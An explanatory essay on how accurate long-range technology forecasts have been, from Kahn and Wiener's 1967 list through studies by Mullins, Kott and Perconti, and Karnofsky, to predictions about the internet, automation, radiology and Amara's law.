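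Kahn and Wiener had been far more confident than that. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts, and they put 25 other innovations on a separate "less likely" list, at odds that Muehlhauser translates as 17% to 83%. They therefore seem to have given each of the 100 a chance above 83%. If they gave each one 90%, their Brier score was about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Their list of "very likely" innovations is hard to read as anything but a set of predictions, although they deny in the book that they are trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

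### Why computing was easier to predict

Albright points out that by 1967 computers and communications equipment had already been getting more capable and cheaper for years. Lower costs let more people try new uses, which helped keep the improvement going. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, a pace he later revised to every two years. Doubling every two years increases the number about 90,000-fold in 33 years. Even doubling every four years would have increased it about 300-fold, so a forecaster could get the rate badly wrong and still be right that most businesses would use computers.

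Forecasters have less margin for error with most physical technologies. Aircraft had also been getting faster for six decades by 1967, but drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, and airline passengers today fly no faster than they did then. The economist John Kay argued more generally in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that anyone in 1966 who projected the past pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more progress than happened. Electronics was the one large area where they would have expected too little.

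Albright advises forecasters to look for sustained trends, but the trend in aircraft speed looked sustained too. The advice is more useful when forecasters also have a reason to expect the trend to last, such as a cycle of falling costs and new uses with no physical limit close by.

### Trends against expert opinion

Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Muehlhauser worked, later commissioned a larger study. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took 761 forecasts from 16 documents by bodies such as NASA and the United Nations. All the forecasts were for at least ten years ahead, and they covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Mullins and other analysts could determine the outcomes of 435. They counted a forecast as correct if the event came within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so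 a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 could be up to three years off. By that rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) were correct.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

The other 15 forecasts used mixed or rarer methods. Forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded three times as often as those based on expert opinion, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report. The three documents that used quantitative trends had success rates of 68%, 43% and 20%, so the choice of document mattered about as much as the method. The subjects also differed, since the United Nations projected the growth of cities, which changes slowly, while RAND's experts predicted "high-IQ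 machines".

Mullins concludes that every method beats an uninformed guess, which would succeed 21% of the time. This doesn't follow for expert opinion, which succeeded only 17% of the time even with some extreme misses removed. The statistical test didn't show that the experts did worse than guessing, but that doesn't mean they did better.

An earlier study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best for predicting when. In Mullins's data, experts did badly at both. Only about a third of the events they forecast happened at all, compared with two thirds of those forecast from quantitative trends.

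The two studies also disagree about whether longer-range forecasts succeed less often. In Mullins's data, the success rate was 34% for forecasts ten years ahead, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. Fye and colleagues found that it fell from nearly 40% for forecasts within ten years to 14% for longer ones. Both studies allowed larger errors on longer forecasts, so a 30-year forecast could be nine years off and still count as a success. Under that rule, the steady success rate in Mullins's data means that the typical error in years grew with the length of the forecast.

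### What the army expected by 2020

The best results come from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), which assessed 81 predictions, nearly all for 2020. They were taken from works of the 1990s, including a policy report, a magazine article and an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the predictions from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and the average was 0.76. Predictions about sensing, communications and other information technology averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright found the same pattern in a different field and period.

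The tests were too different to show that military forecasters were twice as good as the ones Mullins studied. A military prediction passed if a working system existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even a prototype that had only completed its trials. If someone predicted in 1990 that a technology would arrive in 2020 and it arrived in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the prediction as a success, but Mullins would count it as a failure because 2005 falls outside the permitted window of 2011 to 2029.

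Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "it is possible, if research succeeds" into a flat statement that the technology would exist. They didn't count important technologies that nobody in the sample had predicted. A military planner might care more about those, since an army can be badly unprepared for a weapon nobody predicted.

### Muehlhauser's objections

Muehlhauser concluded in a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy that it is hard to learn much from past long-range forecasts. Many are too vague to grade. RAND's experts predicted in 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but they didn't say how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. They also expected a central data store with "wide access" by 1991. The decade in which the internet met that description depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions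 or billions of people.

Hardly any of the forecasters gave probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. The forecasts usually lack a baseline too. Nobody in 1967 polled other informed people about Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations, so nobody can tell whether 45% was better than an ordinary engineer would have managed. The forecasters also had little reason to try hard, because the organisers rarely planned to check the answers.

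Biased selection is a problem mostly in popular arguments, where writers pick a few prescient or absurd forecasts to support their view of whether long-range forecasting works. An essay on technology in The New York Review of Books opens with Lord Kelvin's dismissal of flying machines and a remark attributed, without good evidence, to IBM's Thomas Watson that there was a world market for "maybe five computers". Large studies have a milder form of the problem because some forecasts can't be checked. Mullins could check only 57% of the usable forecasts, and if the rest failed more often, the true success rate was below 35%.

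Muehlhauser criticised even the study his own organisation had commissioned. Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which can produce odd results. For example, a 1980 forecast put the world's population at 6.35 billion in 2000. The real figure was about 6.1 billion, and the population passed 6.35 billion two or three years later. The forecast was therefore well within the permitted error for timing, even though it overestimated the population by more than 200 million people.

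### Why famous futurists score 7% or 47%

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether futurists' poor reputation was a good reason to ignore forecasts about advanced AI. He commissioned a small firm, Arb Research, to collect predictions from the non-fiction of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. The table uses the counts for predictions at least 30 years ahead from Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (June 2022), and its last column is calculated from those counts.

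| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Success rate without the ambiguous ones | Success rate if those count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky. He wrote in 1964 that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he also expected vehicles to travel increasingly a foot or two above the ground. Heinlein did badly. He got one right and 16 wrong among the predictions that Arb rated as difficult.

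The programmer Dan Luu judged a different group much more harshly. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting ever faster progress, got 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Some of the difference from Karnofsky's figures must come from the people graded, since Kurzweil and Kaku made bolder claims than Clarke usually did. But that can't explain why an admirer of Kurzweil put his success rate at 86%, since both scores are for the same person.

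The results differ partly because the admirer counted predictions that were a year or two late as essentially correct, while Luu counted them as wrong. The last column of the table shows that Luu's rule alone would lower the science fiction writers' scores by 4 to 9 percentage points. Arb also sometimes gave credit for a prediction that something "may well" happen, which Luu would have left out because no outcome could prove it false.

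The grading method matters more when a prediction has several parts. Asimov correctly predicted that people would use a phone's screen to see callers, study documents, look at photographs and read passages from books. But if forecasters have an 80% chance of being right about each of four independent details, on average a grader who marks each detail separately will report a success rate of 80%, while one who requires all four to be right will report 41%.

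Even the way ratings are combined can change the result. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, volunteers rated predictions from 1 (true) to 5 (false), using their own intuition where the wording was ambiguous. By Luu's count, 12% of all the ratings were "true", but only 3 of the 105 predictions had an average that rounded to "true". Luu prefers the smaller figure, which is based on a very strict standard. If seven of eight raters choose "true" and one chooses "false", the average is 1.5, on the borderline of rounding to "true".

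A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil*, a similar assessment of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, noted that graders tend to accept vague predictions if they are charitable and reject them if they aren't. Arb's graders weren't always charitable. A commenter on Karnofsky's article pointed out that they marked a 1949 prediction by Heinlein as incorrect. Heinlein had written that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner", and Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961.

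Luu's rules suit someone deciding whether to bet money on a futurist's exact words. Karnofsky was asking whether such people have ideas worth considering, and near misses are informative for that purpose. But he called the three writers' results "fine" without comparing them to a baseline, and he had a stake in the answer because he was arguing that people should take long-range AI forecasts seriously.

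### The internet in the 1990s

In February 1995 the astronomer Clifford Stoll mocked the idea of online shopping and online newspapers in *Newsweek*. He argued that there was no trustworthy way to send money over the internet and that shops needed salespeople. Stoll was right about payments at the time, but he treated the problem as permanent even though engineers were already working on it. Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the networking technology Ethernet, wrongly predicted that the internet would collapse in 1996.

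In 1998 Paul Krugman wrote that by about 2005 the internet's effect on the economy would look no greater than the fax machine's. He was wrong, but investors who expected a large effect lost a great deal of money before that became clear. The Nasdaq share index, which was full of internet companies, fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Online sales grew from under 1% of American retail sales at the end of 1999 to about 16% in 2024. The investors were right that the internet would have a large economic effect, but wrong about how soon the profits would come and which companies would earn them.

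Bill Gates did better with the "wallet PC", a pocket computer that would hold messages, tickets and money. Quartz includes it in a review of predictions from the mid-1990s. According to The New York Review of Books, Gates also said that any such predictions would be judged harshly ten years after publication. Very few people had anything like a wallet PC after ten years, but most people in rich countries carried a smartphone after twenty.

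### Jobs at risk and the end of radiology

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". Together with machine learning researchers, they judged whether computers could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations. They then used those answers in a statistical model to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations, based on how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each one needs. They counted jobs with a probability above 70% as high risk.

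Like Goldman's 300 million, Frey and Osborne's figure measured what machines might be able to do. They said explicitly that they weren't estimating how many jobs would disappear, but many readers took it that way. Between 2013 and 2025, American employers added more than 20 million jobs. Frey and Osborne's method also treated all jobs within an occupation as the same. Economists working for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, looked instead at the tasks individual workers did and estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk.

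It is too early for a final verdict on the 47%, since the second of the two decades ends in 2033, but the ranking of occupations already looks poor. Frey and Osborne gave waiters a 94% chance of being automatable and taxi drivers 89%, but writers only about 4% and graphic designers 8%. They assumed creative work would be among the last things a computer could do. Generative AI reached writing and design first, and Goldman's economists now see AI reducing employment in graphic design, among other fields.

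Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, made a narrower prediction in 2016. "People should stop training radiologists now," he told a conference in Toronto, because within five years AI would read scans better than humans could. He added that it might take ten years, until late 2026.

Hinton was right that image-reading programs would improve quickly, and by 2025 American regulators had authorised hundreds of AI tools for radiology. But hospitals kept hiring radiologists, and in 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed about 55% more of them than in 2016. American training programmes offered a record number of radiology places that year. A doctor who started training in 2017 despite Hinton's prediction would have qualified around 2022, during a shortage. Hinton later told *The New York Times* that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and had been wrong about the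 timing but not the direction.

That defence leaves out the main reason the advice failed. Hinton knew a great deal about neural networks, but his advice depended just as much on how hospitals work. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to other doctors, choose which scans to do, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for the diagnosis. A tool that works well on one kind of scan may fail on another or in a different hospital. And when reading a scan gets faster and cheaper, doctors may order more scans.

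### The long wait for electricity and computers

Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half around 1920, and factory productivity then grew unusually fast. In 1990, the economic historian Paul David explained the delay. Factories had arranged their machines around a central steam engine, which drove them through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor saved little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let owners lay out the building to suit the flow of work. Owners often waited to make this change until the old factory wore out.

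In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, then by nearly 3% a year until about 2004, when growth slowed again.

The length of the delay depends on where the count starts. The boom began about 44 years after the first commercial computers but only 14 years after the IBM personal computer. Similar delays after ChatGPT's release would put a boom from language models between 2036 and 2066. The wait could be shorter, because individuals have taken up chatbots much faster than factories took up motors, but David's explanation is about how long organisations take to rearrange their work, which fast individual uptake may not shorten.

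Two cases are also a small and favourable sample. Economists study electricity and computers because both eventually raised productivity. Supporters of nuclear power also expected it to transform the economy, but it has not done so in the decades since 1975.

### Testing the saying about the short and long run

A popular saying, usually called Amara's law after the American futurist Roy Amara, holds that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Early expectations for the internet fit this pattern only in part. Investors in 1999 expected too much too soon, but Stoll and Krugman had predicted that the internet would have little effect.

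Larger samples give the saying much less support. Mullins found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early, as Fye and colleagues had found earlier, and the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 also missed about equally often in each direction. But Mullins could measure timing only for events that had happened, which excluded 187 of the 423 forecasts in the main analysis, mostly because the event had never happened. Many of those forecasters had expected too much, so the full set probably leans towards optimism over periods of ten years or more, which is the opposite of the saying's claim about the long run.

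Kahn and Wiener's list is another counterexample to the saying. They were looking 33 years ahead, and at least half of what they expected outside computing didn't arrive. Forecasters have also badly underestimated language models' test scores in the short run, which contradicts the saying too. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko argues that technology forecasts are generally too optimistic, as people tend to think, but that there are large exceptions, including computers and mobile phones.

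The saying seems true partly because people apply it to technologies that succeeded. Nobody says that the long-run effects of airships or nuclear mining were underestimated. It works best for the economic effects of technologies that eventually spread, where the product improves first and organisations change later. In *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser offers an impression that fits the evidence better. He thinks futurists have been fairly good at judging what would become technically possible, but have expected it too early and have been poor at predicting social consequences or which products would sell.

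A reasonable starting estimate is that a specific forecast about a new technology, made ten or more years ahead, has between a one in three and a one in two chance of coming true roughly on time. The odds are better for computing forecasts that continue a measured trend in cost or performance. They are worse for forecasts about the economy, only 18% of which succeeded in Mullins's study. A forecast that an occupation will disappear by a given year comes true only if the technology works, employers reorganise around it and customers accept the result. If each of those independently has a 60% chance of happening in time, the forecast has a 22% chance of coming true.
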